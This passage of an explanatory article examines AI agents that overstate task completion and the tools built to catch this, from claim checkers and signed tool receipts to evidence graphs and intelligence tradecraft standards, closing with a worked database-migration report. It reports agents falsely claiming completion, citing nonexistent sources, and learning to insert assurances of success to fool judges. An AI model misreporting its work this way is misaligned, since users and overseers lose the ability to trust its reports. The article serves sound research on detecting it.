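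GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage under the strict rules because it put its tags inside another data format. The researchers had to remove that wrapper to see that many of its answers were right.

#### When someone else takes over

Wang and colleagues also built a scripted test that let them control what changed. In one example, a user asks an agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After the agent has moved the meeting but before it has notified the participants, the correct status is "not finished".

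Across nine deployments, agents falsely reported completion in 6.2% of responses when the second step was unfinished. The researchers then removed the tool for that step and added a note that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose to 64.4%, although the step was still unfinished.

Wang and colleagues caution that the agents may have understood "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. If so, many of these reports were ambiguous rather than false. A follow-up with eight deployments varied the two changes separately, and each increased reports of completion. Whatever the agents meant, a user who sees "completed" may believe the participants know about the new time. A status line should therefore make clear whether it covers the agent's part or the whole request.

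#### Missing reports and wrong reports

Asking agents directly for their status worked better when the status was missing than when it was wrong. When agents had left out their status tag, the researchers asked them which stage they had reached, and 98.1% of 2,654 answers were correct. This was an easy test, because the right answer was always the same. Agents that had wrongly reported completion repeated the error all 820 times the researchers asked them the same question.

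Asking "Are you sure you finished?" may therefore be a poor check on a false claim, but asking the agent to fill in an empty field is often worthwhile. Software should also ask for a missing tag before ending a session. In another of the team's simulations, the software ended the session whenever the tag was missing, which cut short 22.7% of runs, while false claims of completion cut short only 1.6%.

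### Why agents might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, both of which concern what training rewards.

The first is that graders cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of it. During training, a person or another model scores the agent's work, sometimes from the final answer alone. A report that admits to 59 unread files may then score lower than one that claims a full review, so training would discourage the admission. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent satisfies a measure without achieving its purpose. Advani's results make this explanation more plausible, since AI judges gave credit for confident endings even when they had the whole transcript.

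The second is that in training, the agent always did the work it reported, as it would have if the practice tasks were short. Training would then have equally rewarded an agent that learned to finish tasks and one that learned to claim completion, and the difference would appear only when a task became tedious. The usual name for this is goal misgeneralization.

Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation. The most direct support for the first comes from OpenAI, which said that o3, an earlier model, made false claims about its actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. If the first explanation is right, letting graders see the trace should help even on existing training tasks, but if the second is right, it would help only if training also included tasks long enough for agents to leave unfinished. None of these studies made that comparison.

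Guo and colleagues propose another cause. An error such as "file not found" reaches the agent as one short line among many, so the agent may treat it as a minor glitch and carry on. They did not test this either. It could explain the results on the obstructed tasks, but it fits the OverclaimBench results less well, because that study did not break any tools.

Some overclaims may be mistakes. An agent that prints a hundred files with one command might receive a shortened output and assume that it has seen everything. Its report would then rest on a false assumption, which could happen without any reward for looking successful. OverclaimBench's labels don't depend on intention, so they can't distinguish these mistakes from overclaims with other causes. A mistake of this kind is a poor explanation for an agent that finds no dose and then reports one.

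OpenAI has tried to make models report more honestly by training them on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. GPT-5's results in Guo and colleagues' tests suggest that the benefit may be narrow. GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but when it had no tool to download a document, it failed to report this in 72.5% of cases. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it left a possible task unfinished. These models cannot be compared with versions that lacked the training, so their reports might have been even worse without it.

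## Systems that tie an agent's claims to evidence

If a summary marked each statement as observed, inferred or assumed, readers could see where to be careful. But each mark is itself a claim that can be wrong. How far to trust it depends partly on whether the agent, a second model or an ordinary program assigned it.

### Prompts that impose Directive 203

The simplest approach is to instruct the agent to follow the intelligence agencies' standards. Joohn Choe published a prompt of this kind in March 2026 for citizens who investigate with public information. It tells the model to act as a senior intelligence analyst and ranks search results and documents above anything the model learned in training. The model must work out how old its data are, use standard likelihood terms and separate facts from assessments.

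The resulting report starts with a key judgment and a confidence level. It then gives the sources, the uninterpreted facts, the assessment, competing hypotheses and gaps in the information. This layout separates what the agent found from what it concluded. It also makes the model write its main judgment before the facts, which can reduce accuracy if the model hasn't already reasoned it through.

W. Phillip Moore wrote a longer research prompt that credits Choe and combines Directive 203 with other frameworks, such as one for grading medical evidence. He publishes the results in an archive, with the searches, sources and reasoning behind each answer. In one entry, *Joohn Choe's ICD 203 Prompt as the Only Published Analytical Rigor Framework* (2026), the agent identified the prompt it was following as a counterexample to the claim in the title.

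#### A correction that was wrong

In an archive entry from 13 March 2026, an agent checked a claim that Directive 203 has nine tradecraft standards, the last being "visual integrity", and a seven-point likelihood scale from "remote" to "almost certain". The agent found the structure right but two of the labels wrong, and rated the claim "Likely (55-80%)" with high confidence.

That rating doesn't match the finding, because the agent used a likelihood term to express how much of the claim was correct. A likelihood of 55% to 80% means that the claim is probably true but could be false. The agent believed it had established that the claim was partly right and partly wrong. If so, the chance that every detail was correct was zero, and the chance that the structure was right but some labels were wrong was close to 100%.

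One of the two corrections was also mistaken. The agent reported that the directive's term is "almost no chance", not "remote", but ODNI uses both as names for the same band. The claim's actual fault, which the agent did not mention, was that it mixed two sets of terms, taking "remote" from one and "almost certain" from the other.

The search log suggests that the error came from assuming that an ODNI web page about the standards listed all of the directive's terms. Two searches for the text of the directive found nothing, so the agent relied on that page and on secondary sources. It observed that the page gave "almost no chance" as the lowest term, and inferred that "remote" was not in the directive. The rating of high confidence did not reflect the weakness of the assumption behind that inference.

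The archive at least preserves the failed searches, so a reader who doubts the correction can find out what went wrong. An ordinary summary would probably have included only the correction.

Another entry uses the same likelihood band properly, to convey a lack of evidence. The agent had to judge whether Choe's prompt was one of the first and most complete of its kind. It answered "likely" with medium confidence, because nobody had surveyed all the published prompts. But a reader who sees only "Likely (55-80%)" can't tell an uncertain claim from one that is partly false. A separate verdict for partly false claims, such as "partly correct", would remove the confusion.

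### Training a model to confess

In work published in December 2025, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to assess its own work honestly, rather than only asking it to. After answering as usual, the model wrote a second report, called a confession, on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the main answer, so the model had no incentive to hide a shortcut in its confession.

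This addresses the suspicion that agents overclaim because graders reward reports that look successful. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then did not confess it in 4.4% of cases on average.

That figure is encouraging, but it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If a model broke its instructions in 10% of cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess nearly half of its violations. A confession also can't cover errors the model hasn't detected. The agent that pushed its changes to the wrong branch had not detected its mistake, so it could not have confessed it.

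### A second model checks the report

Yang and colleagues built a separate checker, FaithDetector, with GPT-6 Astra. It receives an agent's report and the trace up to that point, but not the user's reaction. It picks out the claims it can check against the trace and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the team had found in earlier reports.

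For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and traces, but only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

They scored both methods by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags. A checker that flagged everything would have perfect recall and poor precision. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

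F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On unfaithful claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21%. The average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question.

Counts are easier to interpret, and the published percentages imply these figures for the 2,356 claims:

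| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 | 78 |
| Unfaithful share of the claims not flagged | 3.3% | 9.8% |

About one in five of the claims was unfaithful, but only about one in 30 of those that FaithDetector let through. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while asking the simple question did not.

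The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement, because FaithDetector was given the list of known error types and also had to work through the claims one at a time, producing evidence for each. The same team designed the detector and labelled the claims, so the detector and the labels could share mistakes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A false statement that nobody extracted as a claim would not count against either method.

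FaithDetector still looks much more useful than the AI judges in Advani's customer service study, which could barely tell true claims of success from false ones. The two studies used different measures and tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. Checking one claim at a time may make the judge less likely to be swayed by a confident ending, or GPT-6 Astra may be better at the work than older models.

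#### Where observation ends

One of FaithDetector's false alarms was about a claim that package-lock.json had been created. FaithDetector flagged it because no record confirmed that the file existed, but the annotators had accepted the file's creation as the normal effect of an installation command.

FaithDetector's warning was technically correct, because the agent inferred that the file existed. But the inference is so safe that few developers would want a warning about it, and if a summary marked every such step as inferred, readers would soon ignore the mark. A labelling system therefore needs a convention for which inferences to treat as observations.

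Annotators could accept claims that a successful command had its normal effects. This works for the lock file but not for the misplaced push, because a successful push to a project with an open pull request often does update that pull request. Annotators may also need to consider how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the agent could have checked. Their choice of rule affects the detector's score, because a stricter rule would count some of its 42 false alarms as correct.

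#### A checker as a training signal

A company could also use a detector's verdicts to train agents to report better. Yang and colleagues warn that the agents might instead learn to evade the detector. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's tools learned to insert assurances of success. An AI judge then scored the results higher, although they were no more accurate.

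The team proposes testing any such evaluator with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. The evaluator should give all three the same credit for the task but prefer the accurate report. The over-hedged report tests whether the evaluator rewards omission.

### Receipts for tool calls

A program can check some claims without relying on a model's judgment. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which software issues a signed receipt every time an agent uses a tool. The signature is a code calculated from the receipt's contents and a secret key, so an agent without the key can't forge a receipt for a test it never ran. The software then compares the agent's claims with the receipts, which adds less than 15 milliseconds to each response.

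The system sorts claims using categories adapted from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge:

- **Perception.** The claim directly quotes what a tool returned.
- **Inference.** The agent concluded it from tool data.
- **Testimony.** The agent took it from an outside website.
- **Absence.** The agent reports that it found no results.
- **Ungrounded.** The claim has no evidence behind it.

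It is useful to add testimony and absence to the categories of observed, inferred and assumed. An agent that reads a ticket price on a website has observed the listed price, but the page may be out of date. An agent whose search finds nothing has observed an empty result, which may be due to a bad search. With these labels, Moore's agent would have had to mark its statement about "remote" as a claim of absence, and a reader might then have asked where it had looked.

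A receipt shows that a call took place and what it returned, but not whether the agent drew the right conclusion. In the Biome case, a receipt would have confirmed that the check ran on 236 files, and the claim "All clean" would still have been unjustified.

### LEDGER's layers

Kim and colleagues' LEDGER lets a program keep the records and a model interpret them. It has three layers:

1. **Trace Records.** A program copies the session transcript unchanged and indexes its messages, tool calls and results. It marks any missing or unfamiliar entries instead of silently leaving them out.
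2. **Evidence Nodes.** A model groups related records into units, such as a command with its output. Files, tables and plots that a reviewer could open also become nodes.
3. **Workflow Nodes.** The model groups those units into phases of the work, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.

The model also draws links, or edges, of six types between the nodes.

| Edge | What it means |
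|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement, constraint or plan sets the context for something else |
| Uses | A step takes a file or other resource as input |
| Produces | A step creates or changes something |
| Informs | A result influences a later analysis, plan or action |
| Checked by | A later validation step checks a change or result |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim or a choice |

A reviewer can start at a claim, follow the "supports" edges back to the evidence, and open the original records. However, the model assigns these edges, so they don't prove that one thing justifies another.

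Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions. In one, they asked an agent to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that finds the shortest path through a series of required stops. The agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how similar functions handle a missing stop, added a safeguard and tested again. Its final status mentioned only one passing test run, but LEDGER's graph showed which run had covered which behaviour. A reviewer could therefore see how much the evidence covered, which overstated claims of success usually get wrong.

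In the other session, an agent analysed daily patterns in air pollution. Its first script failed because an optional software package wasn't available. The graph linked that failure to the repair and the successful rerun. It also placed a table of missing data next to the reported pattern so a reviewer could judge whether there was enough data to support it.

These examples show what a reviewer could find, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers using LEDGER catch more errors or work faster. LEDGER keeps a log of how it built the graph, which helps a reviewer tell the agent's mistakes from LEDGER's.

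None of the six edges stands for an assumption. This limitation is natural in a graph built from a trace, because an agent can assume something without leaving a record. If an agent tests a payment page on a machine that differs from the live system, the graph could show the test supporting the claim that the page works without showing that this support depends on the two machines matching. Kim and colleagues suggest that later versions show uncertainty and missing support in the graph itself.

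### Findings graded before anyone acts on them

*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs malicious software in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and records what the software does. A program then assigns each finding one of three grades, and the grade determines what happens next.

| Grade | Evidence | Permitted use |
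|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | At least one source besides the sandbox reports the same item | Eligible for automatic blocking |
| Attested | Only the sandbox reports it, but it is a behaviour or the sandbox witnessed it directly | Review by an analyst |
| Observed | Only the sandbox reports it, and it is a passive detail such as an address the software contacted | Background information |

The lowest grade here is "observed," which means that the sandbox recorded a detail and nobody has confirmed it. The term could confuse a reader used to contrasting observed facts with inferences.

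The system works out a finding's grade from the available evidence each time someone views the finding, so a new report can raise the grade.

In a trial with 35 malware samples, the system produced 489 findings, of which 48 (9.8%) were corroborated and therefore eligible for automatic blocking. But 34 of the 48 were files that also appeared in MalwareBazaar, the public collection from which the researchers had taken the samples, so those matches were almost inevitable. Kekatos and colleagues point out that only the other 14, which matched a separate list of hostile addresses and sites, were independently confirmed.

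Two sources may repeat the same original report, like two informants who heard a rumour from one colonel. A program can easily count sources, but somebody has to tell it which ones are independent. Because the threshold is one extra source, a single false entry in a public list could also make a harmless address eligible for blocking. The researchers only assigned grades and did not connect them to a system that blocks addresses.

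#### A summary written from graded findings

A small language model, Qwen2.5-14B, then writes a summary for analysts. It never sees the sandbox's raw log, only the graded findings, and it must cite a finding for each statement. A program checks the citations. The model wrote 437 statements in the trial:

- 121 (27.7%) cited findings that existed.
- 263 (60.2%) cited nothing, and the program marked them as unsupported.
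- 53 (12.1%) cited findings that did not exist, and the program deleted them.

No invented citation therefore reached an analyst. But more than two-thirds of the remaining statements were marked as unsupported, which would be tiresome to read. The problem was worst where the sandbox had found little. For the 11 samples with the most findings, 79% of statements had valid citations, so the model seems to have padded its summary when it had little evidence.

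The program checks only that a cited finding exists, not that it supports the statement. An agent that cited a real health check of the old software as proof that the new version was healthy would pass. A brief review by an analyst found no unsupported claims among the cited statements, but the researchers say this was not a full study.

### Can AI-written intelligence meet the standards?

Intelligence agencies face a version of this problem too. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) considers what an AI tool would have to do to meet Directive 203's requirement to separate information from assumptions and judgments. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center.

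McMahon's example is a surveillance team's report on a suspected spy. The suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. If a tool summarises this as "the suspect drove evasively", it replaces three observations with an interpretation. He wants the tool to list the actions first and then add that they may indicate an attempt to escape surveillance, with a citation to a source that describes such behaviour. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

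He also wants exact quotations for anything taken directly from a document, and citations that let an analyst retrace the finding. Judgments should be plausible and fit the evidence. Plausibility is the weakest of these tests, because a language model can easily write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

McMahon thought AI tools might well meet the standard, but he proposed an experiment without running it. To keep his criteria simple, he left out the requirement to explain what would follow if an assumption were wrong, which is the part most useful to a decision-maker.

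He recommended adding a rule to the directive that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The rule would keep a person accountable for the result, although he recognised that analysts may not always know when AI has processed the material they use.

Agencies have since given AI a larger role. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports an April speech by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis. He promised that AI would not do analysts' thinking for them, but would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, and an analyst who starts from a machine's draft may be inclined to accept its conclusion. The 2002 Iraq estimate also lost important caveats in its key judgments.

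Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as possibly the first intelligence report with no human involvement.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, puts a border around its AI-generated products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense. The label discloses that the product is AI-generated, but it doesn't help a reader distinguish a well-supported finding from a guess.

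In a research note published by the CIA (2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that current tradecraft does not explain how analysts should validate a machine's judgments. She proposes that reports separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts that produced them, and that agencies keep audit logs and investigate errors. The views are her own, not the CIA's. Logs and prompts would help an investigator reconstruct a mistake, but separating AI text from human text has the same limitation as the geospatial agency's label.

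She bases part of her case on the claim that AI cannot think, and adds that a language model, if asked, will answer that it can't generate new knowledge. A model's account of its own abilities is poor evidence, as the studies of agents' confidence suggest. Her practical proposals don't depend on whether AI can think, since analysts would need a way to check a machine's judgments either way.

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks researchers how anyone could verify that a language model is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. The unit points out that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources. Receipts and citation checks can expose an invented source, but they can't establish that a summary is objective, because it could cite only genuine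 documents and still leave out one that contradicts it.

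## One run summary rewritten under the rules

The agent tested the OpenCode plugin against a mock client and told the user that it "should start normally" and would not hang, but the plugin then hung. Yang and colleagues allow that "should" and the request to retry left some room for doubt, but the closing assurance went beyond what the test had shown.

Rewritten under the rules, the summary could begin, "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms," and then state what was untested, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." This version still reports what the agent accomplished, and the user would have known from it that their next attempt was the real test.

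That report had to cover only one test and one conclusion. After a longer run, the agent needs a procedure for sorting many claims by what supports them.

### An invented migration

The following example is invented. An online shop is moving four tables of records (customers, orders, invoices and refunds) to a new database. An engineer asks an agent to write the migration, rehearse it on staging, a copy of the shop's system for testing, and make the nightly invoice job work with the new database. She plans to run the migration on the live system, called production, at 22:00. At 16:10, the agent reports:

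> Migration complete, all tests pass. You can run it in production tonight.

The trace contains the following:

- The copy script ended without an error for all four tables. However, it can skip rows it is unable to convert and still end that way.
- The agent counted the rows of customers, orders and invoices in both databases, and the counts matched. It never counted refunds.
- The shop's 64 software tests passed, using a mock database that returns prepared answers.
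- The agent edited the nightly job but did not run it.
- The agent read staging's settings and took production's to be the same.

### How to label the claims

ODNI requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments, but an agent needs a more mechanical way to tell them apart. It could follow these steps before it ends a run:

1. Split the draft report into separate claims.
2. Label a claim "observed" only if a record in the trace shows it for the same object, the same version and the same conditions.
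3. Label a claim "inferred" if it follows from observed records by an argument, and name the premises. These include whatever connects the record to the claim.
4. Label everything else "assumed".
5. Give a conclusion no stronger a label than its weakest necessary premise. "Observed" is the strongest label and "assumed" the weakest, and a premise is necessary if the conclusion can't be true without it.
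6. Write the opening sentence last, under the same rule.

Sometimes the agent can't name what connects a record to a claim. In *Assurance 2.0*, their method for arguing that a system is safe or reliable, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest marking such a gap with an unsupported claim that there is "something missing here". This placeholder keeps the gap visible until somebody fills it.

Real agents have got the object, the version and the conditions wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted an error message to appear on a card for choosing a model. The agent edited a list on the settings page instead, then reported that the message would appear on the card. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol got the version wrong. It reported that its final program produced the required reports in both development cases, but the file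 it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Wrong conditions are harder to notice. Another of Yang and colleagues' agents had to ensure that database tables had the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But its code stopped early if a table's key already combined several columns, so such a table would not get its missing indexes back, which the tests did not show.

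One way to test for a match is to ask whether the record would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a popular measure of this:

Weight of evidence = [*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)]

*P*(*e* | *c*) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *P*(*e* | not *c*) is the chance if the claim is false. A weight near 1 means the evidence separates the two cases well, and a weight of 0 means it doesn't separate them at all.

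Suppose the 64 tests would pass 95% of the time if the shop's software worked with the new database and 90% of the time if it didn't, because the mock returns the same prepared answers either way. Their weight as evidence would be 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. If the row counts would match 99% of the time when the script copied every row and 2% of the time when it skipped some, their weight would be about 0.96. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such figures. They think asking the question informally brings much of the benefit.

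Applied to the migration, the procedure gives these labels:

| Claim | What the trace contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The copy script ended without an error on staging | The script's exit record | Observed |
| Three tables have the same number of rows in both databases | Both sets of counts | Observed |
| Those three tables copied correctly | Matching counts, but no comparison of contents | Inferred |
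| The refunds table copied in full | No count | Assumed |
| The shop's software works with the new database | Tests that used a mock | Assumed |
| The nightly job works | An edit, but no run | Assumed |
| Production has the same settings as staging | Staging's settings only | Assumed |

The conclusion that the migration is ready for production depends on the last five claims, so its label can't be stronger than "assumed". Opening the summary with "Assumed: migration complete" would follow the rule but wouldn't help readers. The agent should run the missing checks or narrow its claim to what the records support.

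The labels describe what a claim is based on, not how probable it is. The agent also assumed that the building would still have electricity at 22:00, which is more likely to be true than many inferences.

### Why the weakest premise matters most

A conclusion can't be more probable than a premise it cannot do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a limit in the other direction: if an argument is valid, the uncertainty of its conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If a conclusion needs every premise and the premises together are enough to establish it, then:

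1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ *P*(conclusion) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that premise *i* is true. Suppose there is a 60% chance that production's settings match staging's and a 95% chance that each of the other four premises is true. These numbers are also invented, and they are generous for the nightly job, which is untested.

- If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁴ × 0.60, or about 0.49.
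- The chance is highest, at 0.60, if the other four premises fail only when the settings also differ.
- The chance is lowest, at 1 − (4 × 0.05 + 0.40) = 0.40, if no two premises ever fail together.

The migration has only about an even chance of being ready, although four of the five premises are each 95% likely to be true. Proving those four beyond doubt would raise the chance only to 60%. Raising the settings premise to 95% instead would bring it to about 77%, if the premises are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and advise aiming for about the same high level in every claim.

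However, the weakest premise sets only an upper limit on confidence in the conclusion, and a conclusion that depends on many sound premises can still be doubtful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part has only seven components, but each needs 99.3% confidence for the seven together to reach 95%. An agent whose conclusion depends on twenty inferences should therefore say how many there are, even if none of them looks weak.

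Premises that the conclusion doesn't need should stay out of the calculation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, dropping an irrelevant premise lowers the upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty from 9/11 to 5/11. Listing every conceivable assumption in a summary could similarly make sound work look doubtful.

The agent can apply the labels without any of these numbers, because it only has to determine whether a matching record exists and whether the conclusion depends on the premise. Numbers would also be hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 proposed methods for quantifying it, all of which could give implausible results.

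### The rewritten summary

Suppose the agent has to stop at 16:10 and can't run any more checks. Its report could begin:

> I recommend against running the migration in production yet. On staging, row counts match for three of the four tables. I have not counted the refunds table, tested the shop's software on the real database, run the nightly job or read production's settings.

The status fields follow, with the time and the revision, which identifies a saved version of the code.

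**Status as of 16:10, revision 8c41d0e**

| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copy customers, orders and invoices on staging | Done | Observed: row counts matched at 15:32. Inferred: the contents are correct |
| Copy refunds on staging | Not checked | Observed: the script ended without an error, but it can skip rows |
| Make the shop's software work with the new database | Not checked | Observed: 64 tests passed, all with a mock database |
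| Edit the nightly job | Done | Observed: this revision contains the edit |
| Run the nightly job on staging | Not done | Observed: the trace contains no run |
| Migrate production | Not done | Waiting for your decision |

"Not done" means the agent knows a step has not happened. "Not checked" means the agent doesn't know whether the result is fine. The last part of the report covers the assumptions that could change the engineer's decision.

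| Assumption | If it is wrong | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Production, like staging, has no time limit on database operations | The copy could stop partway and take the shop offline | Read production's settings, for which I need access |
| The refunds table is complete | Staff could refund a customer twice | Count its rows in both databases and open the list of skipped rows |
| The real database handles the software's requests as the mock does | Customers may be unable to order | Run the 64 tests on the new database in staging |
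| The nightly job works | Customers will not receive invoices | Run it once on staging with email switched off |

The idea of a short list comes from planning. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* focuses on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, according to a blog post on the method with the same title.

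Two other assumptions the agent may have made don't belong in the summary. One is that the team would like the names it gave two new columns. This could easily be wrong, but the engineer would just rename them later. The other is that the database counts rows correctly. Her decision depends on this, but she has no reason to doubt it.

An agent that can write this list can often run the checks, and it should do so before it reports. Three of the four require access only to staging. If they all succeeded, the whole summary could be much shorter:

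> The migration passed its checks on staging. Row counts match for all four tables, the 64 tests pass on the new database and the nightly job ran once. I could not read production's settings. Could you check them for a time limit before you run the migration tonight? A limit could stop the copy partway.

Nobody has tested whether summaries like these help readers make better decisions. A trial could give some engineers the original two sentences and others the rewritten version, then count how many in each group go ahead with the migration. It would need to include both sound and faulty migrations, because if all of them were faulty, a format that made everyone wait would look excellent.

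### Adapting the conventions to an agent

The agent's original report already followed BLUF because it opened with "Migration complete." For an agent, the rule must also limit how strong the opening claim can be, so the agent writes that sentence last, after labelling everything the claim depends on.

A military sitrep omits empty lines to save time on the radio. An agent's reader has a screen, so the summary can have a line for every item in the request, including those the agent did not do or check. Plannotator, a project that makes a tool for reviewing agents' work, gives a sample entry for a migration rehearsal: "not run; staging database unavailable". The health check on an old version showed that a time alone is not enough, and Plannotator advises tying evidence to the exact revision. It also warns that a revision identifies the code but not every outside service the agent used, so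 the row counts in the example have their own time.

Unlike most readers of intelligence, the engineer can open the underlying records, so the rewritten summary cites them instead of claiming "moderate confidence". Likelihood terms are still useful for forecasts. If staging holds a third as many rows as production and the copy took 18 minutes there, the agent could add that the copy will probably take about an hour in production. It should state its assumption that copy time is proportional to the number of rows.

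The CIA's manual recommends a key-assumptions check mainly at the start of a project, but an agent needs one at the end too, when the trace shows which assumptions it has tested since. It should also record assumptions as it makes them. According to the publisher's page for Dewar's RAND book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. An agent may similarly choose a mock database early in a run and forget that choice by the time it writes its report hours later.

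An agent can test many of its assumptions with one command each, while analysts often have to wait for an event to show whether theirs were right. The list of assumptions therefore has a column for checks instead of warning signs.

### Length, hedging and false labels

The full version is many times longer than the two sentences it replaces. That length is worthwhile before a migration that could take a shop offline, but not for every small edit. For minor fixes, Plannotator offers a six-line version that covers the request, the revision, what changed, what the agent validated, open questions or risks, and any effect on documentation. ODNI also lets analysts adapt how they apply its standards to suit a product's purpose, schedule and readers.

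Short forms can become too routine to be useful. In Plannotator's example of a minor fix, the line for open questions and risks contains "None identified." This could mean the agent looked for risks and found none, or that it didn't look. The line could instead name the most important condition the agent didn't test, in about the same space.

Labels could also encourage an agent to hedge too much. It might write, "I attempted the migration on staging but cannot confirm that it works." This contains no false claim, but it leaves out the three tables with matching counts. The procedure should therefore also require the agent to report a result as observed when a matching record exists. When an agent corrects an earlier report, Yang and colleagues also want it to name the remaining action and the record that would confirm that action.

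A little evidence suggests that admissions of incomplete work are reliable. In *AgentSWE*, none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. But a report could omit successful work without conflicting with the records, so this result doesn't show that those agents reported all their progress.

An agent can also write "observed" beside something it never saw, just as agents have misstated the scope of their reviews when asked to state it. The label makes the error easier to find, because the agent has to cite a record for the right object and version, and software can look that record up. Items marked "done" still deserve to be checked first, since *AgentSWE* found nine unsupported reports and all nine claimed completion. In one case, a judge found no matching citations, and one round later Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete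 and validated, with all its citations resolving.

An assumption the agent left out is harder to detect, because there is no label to check. The engineer would notice if the nightly job was missing from the status table by comparing the table with her request. She would not notice a missing line about production's settings, because she never mentioned them, so finding that gap takes someone who knows how the two systems differ. Plannotator advises reviewers to treat an agent's claims as leads to follow up and holds whoever presents the work responsible for the report's accuracy.
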